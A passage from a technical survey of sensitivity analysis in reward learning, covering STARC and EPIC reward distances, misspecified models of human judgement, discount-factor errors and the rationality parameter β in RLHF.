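A reasonable compromise is to vary the assumptions separately, then combine the ones that changed the result most, though this can miss assumptions that matter only together. If there is enough compute, the analyst can fit reward models for every combination and train policies only where those reward models disagree, since policy training usually takes the most compute. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to predict a policy's early response to a changed reward model from samples of the current policy, which may reduce the amount of policy training needed.

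### Putting rewards on a common scale

A larger raw distance between two inferred rewards doesn't always mean a larger effect on the ranking of policies. To calculate this distance, we square the difference in reward for each answer, add up the squares and take the square root. In the example, if we first set the average reward of the three answers to 0, halving β to 0.5 moves the reward by 2.06 but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Assuming 10% flips moves it by only 1.48 but reverses the choice between the two policies.

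*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the raw distance between two rewards can be arbitrarily large when they rank all policies the same way, and arbitrarily small when they rank them in opposite orders. Multiplying a reward by a million produces the first case, and pairing a tiny reward with its negative produces the second. The paper's alternative, the STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance, takes three steps to compute.

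The first step is to remove differences between reward functions that never change the ranking of policies. One is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to every situation and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward for each move, where γ is the discount factor. For example, a delivery van might get an extra point for every step towards its destination and lose a point for every step away. Without discounting, a van that starts five steps away gains 5 extra points by the time it arrives, whatever route it takes. Another is how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes. If two outcomes are equally likely, a reward of 10 for one and 0 for the other has the same average as a reward of 5 for both.

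The second step is to divide each reward by its overall size, so that multiplying it by a positive number has no effect. The third is to measure the distance between the results. In the version that Skalse and Abate (2024) use in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, the formula is:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ × ‖ R₁\*/‖R₁\*‖ − R₂\*/‖R₂\*‖ ‖

R\* is the smallest reward that differs from R only in the ways just described, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when one reward is the negative of the other.

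For a single question to a chatbot, setting the average reward to 0 removes the harmless differences. In the example, Bradley-Terry gives A, B and C standardised rewards of 0.60, 0.19 and −0.78. Assuming 10% flips gives 0.55, 0.24 and −0.80, a distance of 0.04 from the Bradley-Terry rewards. Halving β gives a distance of 0, and assuming a length bonus of 1.00 gives a distance of 0.18.

A STARC distance of only 0.04 can reverse a decision when the choice is close to begin with, as it was in the example. Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance bounds the worst possible regret from above and below, up to constants that depend on the environment, when regret is a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. The example is consistent with this result. If 10% of labels really are flipped, choosing the risky policy gives a regret of 0.19 out of a possible 4.76, or about 4%.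 It therefore makes sense to report the STARC distance alongside the tipping points, because a reversal can lead to little regret, and a large distance may not affect the choice at hand.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It removes potential shaping, then calculates the correlation between the two rewards across a chosen set of situations. EPIC doesn't require knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes, which helps when the AI system may later work somewhere new. But Skalse and colleagues prove that it can't limit regret the way STARC does. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, they also found a correlation with regret of 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for EPIC. Both correlations depend on how the analyst measures size and distance,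 and one choice reduced EPIC's to 0.05, so a report should specify the version used.

Gleave and colleagues also explain why comparing trained policies is not enough. Suppose people rank three destinations A > B > C, but the inferred ranking is A > C > B. A robot goes to A under either ranking, so the error has no visible effect until someone closes the road to A and the robot goes to C, the destination people rank last.

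When there is no true reward to compare with, one proposal is to group inferred rewards by distance and trust the larger groups more, because several methods produced similar results. This is risky in sensitivity analysis. If nine of ten models ignore length bias, they may well form the largest group because they share that mistake.

Standardising also removes something that matters in RLHF. If π₀ is the starting policy and λ is the KL coefficient, which sets the penalty for moving away from it, the ideal trained policy gives each answer a probability proportional to:

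π₀(answer) × exp(r(answer)/λ)

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) shows that adding a constant to the reward of every answer to the same prompt does not change the trained policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. Suppose the starting policy gives A, B and C equal probability, and λ is 1. The trained chatbot gives C about 4% of the time if the analyst assumes β = 1, and 0.3% if the analyst assumes β = 0.5, which doubles the inferred rewards. STARC treats the two sets of rewards as identical, but a 4% chance of C could matter a lot if C is dangerous. An analyst who compares trained policies should therefore say whether λ stayed the same or was adjusted for each model of human judgement.

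### Separating disagreement from noise

Two fits can differ because of their assumptions or because of chance. In the example, the required chance of A was 70% with no flips and 77% with 10% flips. If 100 people voted on each pair, sampling error alone gives the 70% a margin of about 12 percentage points, so the choice of policy was uncertain even before the analyst considered flips. With 10,000 votes per pair, the margin is about 1 point, but the models still differ by 7 points. *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (2018) notes that the range of results from equally plausible choices is often considerably larger than the uncertainty from sampling.

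To measure the two separately, the analyst can draw a random resample of the votes, fit every model to it, record the differences between models, and repeat many times. Using the same resample for every model matters because an unusual batch of votes affects them all, so its effect on the differences partly cancels out. The same applies to random seeds. If policies trained with two seeds under one human judgement model differ as much as policies trained under two different human judgement models, the runs don't show that the choice of model had any effect.

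Distances between rewards need a similar baseline. Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances for a simulated robot arm on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimate for two rewards that rank all policies identically was 0.90, although the true distance is 0, probably because the estimate adds up absolute values, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward for reaching a slightly different goal and 1.71 for the exact opposite reward. The three estimates were in the right order, but someone who saw only the 0.90 would have reported a large disagreement that didn't exist. The analyst could get a baseline by measuring the distance between two refits under the same human judgement model.

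### Where the method comes from

Economists and statisticians developed most of these ideas for data that can't settle a question without further assumptions. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) recounts Edward Leamer's 1983 argument that an inference is not believable "if it can be reversed by minor changes in assumptions". One of Leamer's examples was a claim that executions deter murder. Other economists showed that this result depended on which variables and observations were included. Leamer wanted researchers to try a range of assumptions wide enough to be credible, and to trust the conclusion only if the resulting range of answers was narrow enough to be useful. In *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?*, published by the research transparency organisation BITSS, he describes designing both local tools, which change an assumption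 slightly, and global ones, which find the set of conclusions that follows from a whole set of assumptions.

Critics replied that the choice of range is arbitrary. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* argues that Leamer's technique of reporting the most extreme estimates leaves as much room for arbitrary choices as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. Fixing the plausible set in advance reduces this problem, though someone still has to choose the set. *The fragility of sensitivity analysis* proves that including the true model in the set is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust result. A conclusion may hold under every model in a set that omits the true one, and a conclusion that fails under one model may still be correct.

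Paul Rosenbaum developed a way to report tipping points. In a medical study without random assignment, patients who took a drug may differ from those who didn't in ways that nobody recorded. Rosenbaum's bounds show how strongly a hidden difference would have to affect the odds of taking the drug before it could explain the apparent benefit. The length bonus works similarly. The 70% vote for A means odds of 7 to 3, so length would have to multiply the odds of choosing A by about 2.3 to account for all of A's lead over B. This is the same tipping point as a bonus of 0.85, but readers may find the multiplier easier to judge.

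Charles Manski's work on partial identification deals with cases where even unlimited data would leave several answers open. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) recommends reporting what economists call the identified set, which is all the answers compatible with the data and with assumptions the researcher can defend. If the flip rate is anywhere from 0 to 10%, the identified set for the gap between A and B runs from 0.85 to 1.10, and for the gap between B and C from 1.99 to 3.66. Each flip rate gives one value for each gap, and the analyst has to keep those two values together. Combining 0.85 with 3.66 would raise the required chance of A to 81%, which no single flip rate in this range produces.

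Manski criticises "dueling certitudes", in which researchers make different assumptions and publish exact but contradictory predictions. With the votes on A, B and C, one team could assume no flips and recommend the risky policy, while another assumes 10% flips and recommends the steady one. Manski also sees no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, which is a reason not to choose Bradley-Terry for its simplicity.

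An identified set can be too wide to help. Vansteenberghe describes an analysis of US interest rates after 1979 from which it was impossible to tell whether the central bank had responded to inflation strongly enough to stabilise it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes methods that avoid the issue by picking one reward from the compatible set, sometimes whichever one the optimisation algorithm returns. This is harmless if all the rewards in the set lead to the same decision, but the analyst has to check that they do.

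The method for trying assumptions in combination comes from multiverse analysis in psychology. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed a study of 275 women, which had found that the link between fertility and religiosity differed between single women and those in relationships. The original researchers had to decide, for example, which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile and whether a woman who was dating counted as single. Steegen and colleagues listed 180 combinations of reasonable choices, dropped 60 that were inconsistent, and ran the analysis on the other 120, of which only 7 gave a statistically significant result.

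This doesn't mean that the effect has a 7 in 120 chance of being real, because listing more ways to define fertile days would change the fraction without adding any evidence. The same caution applies when a policy wins under five of the eight models in the table above. The analysis is useful for tracing which choices produce which results.

Specification-curve analysis follows the same approach as multiverse analysis. It differs in how researchers display the results, according to the entry on *Multiverse analysis* by FORRT, a project that teaches open research practices. A multiverse analysis typically uses a histogram. A specification curve sorts the results from lowest to highest and marks underneath each one the choices that produced it, so readers can see whether one assumption accounts for all the results at one end.

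### How often researchers report such an analysis

Sensitivity analysis over alternative models of human judgement appears to be rare in reward learning, though there seems to be no published count. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper reviews work on inverse reinforcement learning and names only two earlier papers that analyse robustness to wrong models of behaviour in general, one of which was their own. It also cites a few on particular errors, such as overlooked options. Psychologists have had longer to adopt the systematic study of alternative analyses, but Heyman and Vanpaemel's *Multiverse analyses in the classroom* still describes it as "rather uncommon" in psychology.

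Reward-learning papers often include a "sensitivity" or "noise" test, but these tests usually measure how well a training method copes with errors that the researchers added. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) swaps the preferred and rejected answers in a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs, which it calls a standard protocol. *CleanRM* (2026) varies the share of noisy labels from 5% to 20%, along with the amount of clean feedback available. These experiments don't show how the conclusions would change if the original labels already contained errors of a kind that the method doesn't assume.

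Random flips can also be a poor stand-in for realistic errors. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small AI model judged clips of a simulated cart balancing a pole and got 46% of the comparisons wrong. The system trained on its judgements still learned the task, but one trained with the same share of random errors failed completely. The judge was an AI model, but human errors may also depend on what is being compared, so the plausible set should vary which labels are wrong as well as how many.

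Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closer to a full analysis. In the appendix to their study of how people compare clips, they take the preferences from each of five experiments, infer the reward under two models of human judgement, such as partial return and regret, and compare how well the resulting policies perform. They could measure performance because they had chosen the true reward. When the true reward is unknown, an analyst could still fit both models and report where the policies differ, but wouldn't know which policy was better.

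## Can a small error in the human model cause a large error in the learned reward?

Every model of human judgement is at least slightly wrong, so an analyst needs to know whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the learned reward. If they do, improving the model is worthwhile even though it will never be perfect. Otherwise, two models that are almost impossible to tell apart could lead to opposite conclusions.

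Theorists have proved results that support both answers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are optimistic that better models of people will produce better rewards. Skalse and Abate conclude in their 2024 paper on sensitivity that very mild errors can be disastrous. The theorems are compatible because they use different measures of error and different assumptions about which rewards are possible.

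### An adversarial example and a reassuring bound

Hong and colleagues describe the reward with numbers called parameters, such as how much a person values reaching a goal. An observer watches the person act and infers the parameters that make the observed actions most probable under the assumed human model. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's actual action probabilities and the assumed ones. It is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they move apart.

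Their first theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel to any angle. It shows that for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards, so it has no limit if the candidates can be arbitrarily far apart.

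One of their examples works like a slider from 0 to 1, on which people pick a point. Some people prefer the left end and others the right, and the observer assumes that everyone is noisily rational. This is true of the person being observed, except that if they strongly prefer the left end, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a point inside one tiny window. Suppose the window is at the right end and covers a trillionth of the slider. With β = 1, this person picks a point in the window about once in 1,700 choices, so their behaviour is very close to the model. But if the only recorded choice falls in the window, the observer wrongly infers that they prefer the right end.

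Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The person's bias has to apply to exactly the actions that the observer recorded, and not to other actions very close to them. A longer record of the same person would mostly contain ordinary choices that point to the left.

Their second theorem rules out such cases with two assumptions. One is that a single set of parameters fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which concerns how the logarithm of an action's probability changes as the parameters change. Its graph must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, so it can have only one peak. Both the person's real behaviour and the assumed model must satisfy this. The intuition they offer is that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under these assumptions:

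average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The left side averages over the datasets that the person might produce, and the right side over the situations that the person actually encounters. Because the error on the left is squared, halving the bound on the distance itself requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. A smaller divergence lowers the upper limit on the error, but this doesn't guarantee that every refinement of the human model reduces the error. Hong and colleagues therefore go further than the theorem when they say that refining the human model will steadily improve the reward.

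Strong log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give the example of a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is the best move when a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so the probability of going up has two peaks.

Even when the assumptions hold, the bound may be too loose to be useful. For a short-sighted person who plans with discount factor γ′ when the observer assumes γ, Hong and colleagues prove that the average divergence is at most:

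2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this limit is 500. A model with a divergence close to 500 would be useless, so the limit is too loose to show that an error of 0.01 in γ is harmless in practice. We need experiments to find out how large the resulting errors typically are.

### Tests on grids and a lunar lander

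Hong and colleagues first simulated people crossing 8 × 4 grids that contained lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The observer assumed that people were noisily rational and had neither bias, and inferred the value of the goal from their behaviour. In all three grids, when behaviour was close to the observer's model, the error in the inferred reward was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

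They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the player's actions. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning the game.

Ten people then played a version with simpler controls, and Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate their combined play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer started with a model of a near-perfect player, and Hong and colleagues gradually mixed in the imitated human play. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the share of human play increased, and there was no sign that a small remaining error in the model could cause a large error in the inferred position.

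This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Each improved model was a blend of the old model and the correct one, whereas a real researcher might correct one bias and leave another untouched. The observer also had to infer only one number, within fixed limits. In the grids, the goal had to be worth between 1 and 4, so the observer could not have concluded that people value lava.

### How a tiny error can reverse the reward

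Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward. In their definition, an assumed model is ε-robust to a person's real way of behaving if four conditions hold (ε is now a distance between rewards, not a rate of flipped labels):

1. Any reward that explains the person's behaviour under the assumed model is within ε of the true reward.
2. The same would be true if the assumed model were correct.
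3. The person never behaves in a way that is impossible under the assumed model.
4. The assumed model and the person's real way of behaving are different.

They measure distance with STARC, which runs from 0 for identical rankings of policies to 1 for opposite ones. They prove that, for the usual noisily rational models, the guarantee holds only if the person behaves exactly like someone who fits the model but has a slightly different reward. The rater with a length bonus of 0.10 meets this condition, because their votes match those of an unbiased rater who likes long answers slightly more.

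In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate used a simpler standard, under which the learned reward only needs to have the same best policies as the true one. By this standard, a common version of noisy rationality is robust to any person who takes each action at least some of the time and the best ones most often, whatever the exact frequencies. The assumption that people act perfectly is not robust to any error. In both papers, errors in β alone do not change the ranking of policies.

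Small changes in behaviour cause more trouble under the 2024 paper's stricter standard. Suppose β = 1, one person values A 0.01 more than B, and another values B 0.01 more than A. The first chooses A 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. Their behaviour differs by only half a percentage point, but their rewards are opposites, with a STARC distance of 1. For the same reason, no continuous model, meaning one in which a small change in the reward causes only a small change in behaviour, can guarantee a STARC distance below 1 when the observed behaviour is slightly off.

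Skalse and Abate concede that this example isn't very worrying in itself, because few people have rewards so close to zero. But requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't solve the problem. One person might value A at 100.01 and B at 100, and another might value them the other way around. These rewards are large, but only the 0.01 difference between A and B affects choices.

A mistake about the preferences of someone who is nearly indifferent would usually do them little harm, unless their choices are split almost evenly because they find an important difference hard to see.

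### A worked example with discounting

The most surprising results in the 2024 paper concern the discount factor, γ. Suppose a shopper can buy something on credit or walk away. Buying is worth 197 now, and repayment costs 200 one step later. The shopper plans with γ = 0.98, so the deal seems to be worth 197 − 0.98 × 200 = 1, and they usually take it. On reflection, they would use γ = 0.99, which makes the deal worth 197 − 0.99 × 200 = −1.

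An observer who assumes the shopper plans with γ = 0.99 sees them buying and infers that the deal is worth 1. An assistant trained on that reward would arrange more purchases that the shopper would regret.

Potential shaping explains why the shopper's behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake. Another shopper might gain 1 from buying and never have to repay anything. We get the original shopper's reward from this one by adding 0.98 × 200 = 196 to the value of buying and subtracting 200 at repayment. These changes cancel out for anyone who plans with γ = 0.98, so the two shoppers behave identically. With γ = 0.99 they don't cancel, and the deal is worth 2 less to the original shopper than to the other.

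A smaller error in γ can do the same damage if the amounts are larger. If the shopper plans with γ = 0.989, a deal worth 1,979 now and costing 2,000 later again seems to be worth 1 but is really worth −1. If the size of rewards has no limit, any error in γ can do this damage, however small the error is.

We can also shape the reward in the other direction, so that the shopper loses reward now and gains it later. As the amounts grow, the two shaped rewards become almost exact opposites when judged with γ = 0.99, but the shopper behaves the same under both. Exact opposites are 1 apart, so any reward the observer infers must be at least 0.5 away from one of them. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a right angle, so the inferred reward may be no more useful than an unrelated one. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in any environment where actions affect what happens next, under any model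 in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged.

They prove a similar result for mistaken beliefs about the effects of actions. For example, suppose that when a robot on a slippery floor tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One person gives a reward of 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. The two people would steer the robot identically on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves straight right, the same action would earn 1 from the first person and −1 from the second.

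Even if the robot slips diagonally only 1% of the time, a reward of 199 for slipping and −1 for going straight averages 1. Serious accidents are also rare and matter a great deal, so a small error about how likely people think accidents are could greatly change what the observer infers about them.

Skalse and Abate's 2024 theorems rule out any general guarantee that nearly correct discount factors and beliefs give similar rankings of policies. In 2023, they had expected the rankings to be similar and left the question for later work.

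### Why the two answers differ

One reason is that the two groups measure distance differently. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the observer already knows that repayment costs the shopper 200, so it only has to infer the value of buying. It infers 199, but the true value is 197. Under parameter distance, which Hong and colleagues use, this error is small, about 1% of the true value. Under STARC, the distance is 1, because taking the deal is optimal under the learned reward but not under the true reward. Skalse and Abate criticise parameter distance for this reason. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist and suggest them for future work. They chose parameter distance partly because the learned reward may later guide a policy in an unfamiliar environment, where even a small disagreement could have large effects.

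The groups also disagree about whether to assume that the best-fitting reward is unique. If both the value of buying and the cost of repayment are unknown, infinitely many pairs fit the shopper's behaviour. Hong and colleagues set this aside as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that the best-fitting reward is not unique in most real cases, and they call strong log-concavity an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

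Strong log-concavity helps reconcile the two results because it prevents two different rewards from producing exactly the same choices. If they did, a reward halfway between them would have to make every action more likely at once, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1. The condition therefore excludes the pairs of rewards on which the shopper and robot examples depend, and guarantees that rewards with very different parameters lead to noticeably different behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that a model needs a property of this kind to tolerate small changes in behaviour, and that continuous models lack it under the STARC distance.

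Finally, Hong and colleagues bound the average error over datasets, whereas Skalse and Abate's guarantee fails if a single pair of rewards violates it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case and that the inferred reward could still be accurate for most true rewards. They suggest considering only a set of likely rewards, which might avoid the negative results as long as the set includes the true reward. For example, if only one kind of move can earn reward, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

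Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when strong log-concavity fails could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it. Their experiments test whether errors follow the pattern that the bound predicts, but don't directly check whether strong log-concavity holds. An analyst with real data would also find this hard to check.

The negative results are most relevant to robots and AI agents that act over many steps, since comparisons of single chatbot responses involve no later steps. For longer tasks, the plausible set should include several discount factors and several beliefs about risk, even ones that differ only slightly. It would also help to gather evidence about how large the rewards for delayed or rare events can be. Hong and colleagues' experiments had limits on these rewards built in, which may be one reason they went well.

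### Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared the harm done by irrational behaviour with the harm done by misunderstanding it. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and the illusion of control. An observer watched each simulated person and assigned a probability to every possible reward. The observer's score was the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward, so lower was better.

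In one set of tests, the simulated people acted in 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards. An observer who ignored their behaviour and treated all 64 rewards as equally likely would have a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.16. Observers who wrongly assumed noisy rationality could do worse than this, because a wrong model can make an observer confident in the wrong reward. For example, an observer who assigns a probability of only 1% to the true reward has a log loss of 4.61.

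The kind of irrationality made a small difference to the score when the observer used the correct model, but using the wrong model made a much larger difference. In an icy grid, for instance, a person walked to a nearby reward because they didn't look far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. An observer who assumed noisy rationality inferred that the distant reward couldn't be much better.

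An approximate model of the person's irrationality often worked better than assuming noisy rationality. This was true for observers who knew the kind of irrationality but not its strength, and for observers who confused two forms of short-sightedness, gradually discounting the future and ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps. This suggests that an analyst with a limited budget should try several kinds of bias before testing many strengths of the same one.

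Some irrational people were even easier to learn from than rational ones if the observer had the right model. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible rewards that differed in how much the driver valued speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four, and the observer scored 1.383, almost exactly the 1.386 expected from guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough. This revealed more about what they wanted, and the observer scored 0.690, about as well as someone who had narrowed the four rewards to two.

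All these people were simulated, and their true rewards and biases were known. Chan and colleagues also note that a learner needs a precise model of irrationality to benefit from it in this way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite the experiments as evidence that wrong models can cause large errors and that making the models less wrong can reduce those errors. The second claim agrees with Hong and colleagues' findings. Large errors are possible, but in the simulations so far, models closer to the truth have usually given better rewards.

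### When comparisons don't fit Bradley-Terry

Pukdee and colleagues proved that when people compare responses, Bradley-Terry training finds the closest available match to the actual vote shares, even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. They tested this in 2026 with two artificial datasets. One followed Bradley-Terry and the other didn't, but both had the same closest match. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were near that match in both cases, with typical errors of 0.10 and 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. The predicted vote shares were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when Bradley-Terry was true and 6.6 when it was false.

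More data therefore brings the reward closer to the best match, but it can't make a false model fit. In this experiment the best match was also the intended reward, because Pukdee and colleagues altered the votes in a way that preserved it. With real votes, the best match may differ from the intended reward.

The result gives some reassurance about small errors. If the actual vote shares are close to those that Bradley-Terry would predict from the true reward, the fitted model's predictions will also be close to the actual shares on pairs that people compared often, because the fitted model must match the votes at least as well as the true reward does. But on near-unanimous pairs, where the logistic curve is almost flat, a small error in a vote share can still cause a large error in the reward.

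Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. Pukdee and colleagues point out that two responses stay in the right order as long as the error in the gap between their rewards is smaller than the gap itself. Near-unanimous pairs are therefore fairly safe if the developer only needs a ranking, but much less safe if the developer faces a choice like the one between the risky and steady policies.

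Pukdee and colleagues also give a way to judge whether Bradley-Terry is a reasonable assumption. It holds if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from two separate sources. A developer could arrange this by using one system to write good answers and another to write bad ones. If each preferred answer is instead an edit of the rejected one, the two are not independent and Bradley-Terry may not fit. Statistical tests for independence are hard to apply to data as complex as written answers.

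### People who are still learning what they like

Most human judgement models assume that a person chooses in the same way throughout the data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who improve with experience, such as someone who tries several film genres before discovering that they like thrillers. An observer sees the choices but not how much the person enjoyed each film.

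They first assume only that the person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then recommend well by copying the person's latest choice, and its total regret exceeds the person's by at most a fixed amount. But the observer can't recover the full reward. For example, a person who always watches thrillers might love thrillers and dislike everything else, or might enjoy all genres equally. If thrillers become unavailable, the observer has no basis for choosing a replacement.

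The observer can infer more if the person continues to choose noisily. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a known β and a person whose estimates of the rewards gradually approach the true values. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option and fits the noisily rational model to these counts, ignoring the fact that the person was learning.

Suppose β = 1 and a person splits 100 choices evenly between two genres, then settles into choosing one of them 90% of the time. After another 100 choices, the total split is 70–30, which gives an estimated reward gap of 0.85 when the true gap is 2.20. If the person instead makes 10,000 choices after settling, the estimate rises to about 2.15. The human judgement model is wrong about the early choices, but they affect the estimate less as later choices accumulate.

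Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this way for any number of options, and extend the result to tasks with many situations. The limit on the error is weaker when the person rarely chooses some option, because the observer has little evidence about how much they dislike it. The results are purely theoretical, and they assume that people's estimates eventually become accurate. A person who never discovers that a favourite option is harmful would keep choosing it, and more data would only make the observer more confident that they want it.

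## When does the rationality parameter matter?

Two results about the rationality parameter β seem to contradict each other. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that an observer who assumes noisy rationality with the wrong β still ranks every policy correctly. This holds even if β depends on what the person wants, for example because people with more at stake take more care. No other error in the noisily rational model always preserves the ranking; a wrong discount factor, for example, can change it. Yet *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that assuming too high a β can have "dire effects" on the learned reward.

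The theorem assumes that an observer has unlimited data from one source of behaviour and that rewards can take any size. Under those assumptions, a wrong β only changes the scale of the inferred reward. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, a robot had only five pieces of feedback, and every candidate reward had the same overall size. The robot couldn't rescale the reward to make up for a wrong β, so the error affected which reward seemed most likely.

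### A few votes and a prior belief

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that answer A is better than answer B by 1, and a 10% chance that B is better by 1. Five people vote, and B wins 3–2. Each vote for B multiplies the odds that B is better by exp(β), and each vote for A divides them by the same amount. The 3–2 result therefore multiplies the initial odds of 1 to 9 by exp(β). If the developer assumes β = 1, the probability that B is better rises to 23%, and A is still the better choice. If the developer assumes β = 5, it rises to 94%, and B looks clearly better. The better choice switches from A to B at β = ln 9, or about 2.20.

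If A is better and the true β is 0.5, at least three of the five people will vote for B about 28% of the time. When that happens, a developer who assumes β = 5 will switch to the worse answer. With 1,000 votes, A would lead by about 245 on average, and a developer who assumed any positive β would almost certainly favour A.

Ghosal and colleagues explain why overestimating β tends to do more harm than underestimating it. A higher β makes the robot treat each choice as stronger evidence, so a mistake counts exponentially more against the true reward. In the example, if A is better, a vote for B has a probability of 27% under β = 1 but only 0.7% under β = 5. One mistaken vote can therefore almost rule out the truth. A low β keeps the robot closer to its prior belief, which is safer when people make mistakes.

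They also try to prove that when the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is always among the best-fitting ones, whatever β the robot assumes. This isn't true in general. If A could be better than B by either 1 or 2, a vote for A always fits a gap of 2 better, even when the true gap is 1. The advice to choose a low β when in doubt therefore depends more on their simulations than on this proof.

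In the simulations, a robot had to infer how much a person valued each of four tile colours on a 10 × 10 grid. Simulated people demonstrated routes, compared pairs of routes, or chose when to stop the robot. One version of the robot assumed β = 1. Another version first estimated β from calibration tasks, in which people pursued four known rewards and gave five responses for each. The estimates were off by about 0.05 on average.

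When people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the robot with the fitted β did far better than the one with the default β = 1, and about as well as a robot given the true value. When people were less noisy than β = 1 implies, using the default did little harm to the robot's routes, although its estimates of the colours' values were less accurate.

### Can a fitted β stand in for a bias?

Ghosal and colleagues claim that a noisily rational model with a fitted β can approximate many systematic biases. They tested this on simulated people who were short-sighted, and on others who paid too much attention to the most intense moment of an experience. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best policy and 1 is as bad as acting at random. When the simulated people had both biases, a robot that assumed β = 1 had an average regret of 0.37, compared with 0.11 for one with a fitted β and 0.05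 for one with a correct model of both biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two results are not clearly different.

A fitted β can help here because it stops the robot from drawing strong conclusions from behaviour that its model explains poorly. For short-sighted demonstrations, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 closed much of the gap with the fitted β, while raising it to 5 made the results worse. This suggests that much of the benefit of fitting came from not overestimating β.

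Fitting β didn't help when people were too optimistic about the chances of good outcomes. The best-fitting β varied from one reward to another, so a value fitted on the calibration tasks didn't carry over well. When the optimism was extreme, people's behaviour was also about equally far from what the noisily rational model predicted under every candidate reward, so the robot had little basis for choosing between them. Rewards were also hard to tell apart when people were extremely short-sighted, even though the model fitted that behaviour closely, so a good fit wasn't enough to identify the right reward.

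The claim should also fail for any bias that consistently favours one kind of answer. In the earlier example, 62% of people chose B over a better answer, A, because B's format was familiar. Every positive β implies that B is better, and changing β only changes the size of B's lead. A negative β would put A ahead but would also reverse the ranking of every pair that the format doesn't affect. Fitting β is therefore a poor remedy for a preference for long or flattering answers. Ghosal and colleagues themselves caution against forcing all human behaviour into the noisily rational model.

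### Several kinds of feedback

People may be much more reliable at one kind of feedback than another. Someone who steers a robot badly may still be good at telling which of two routes is better. If their demonstrations favour one reward and their comparisons favour another, the ratio between the β for demonstrations and the β for comparisons determines how much weight each gets. Changing the units of reward can't correct a wrong ratio, because both kinds of feedback depend on the same reward.

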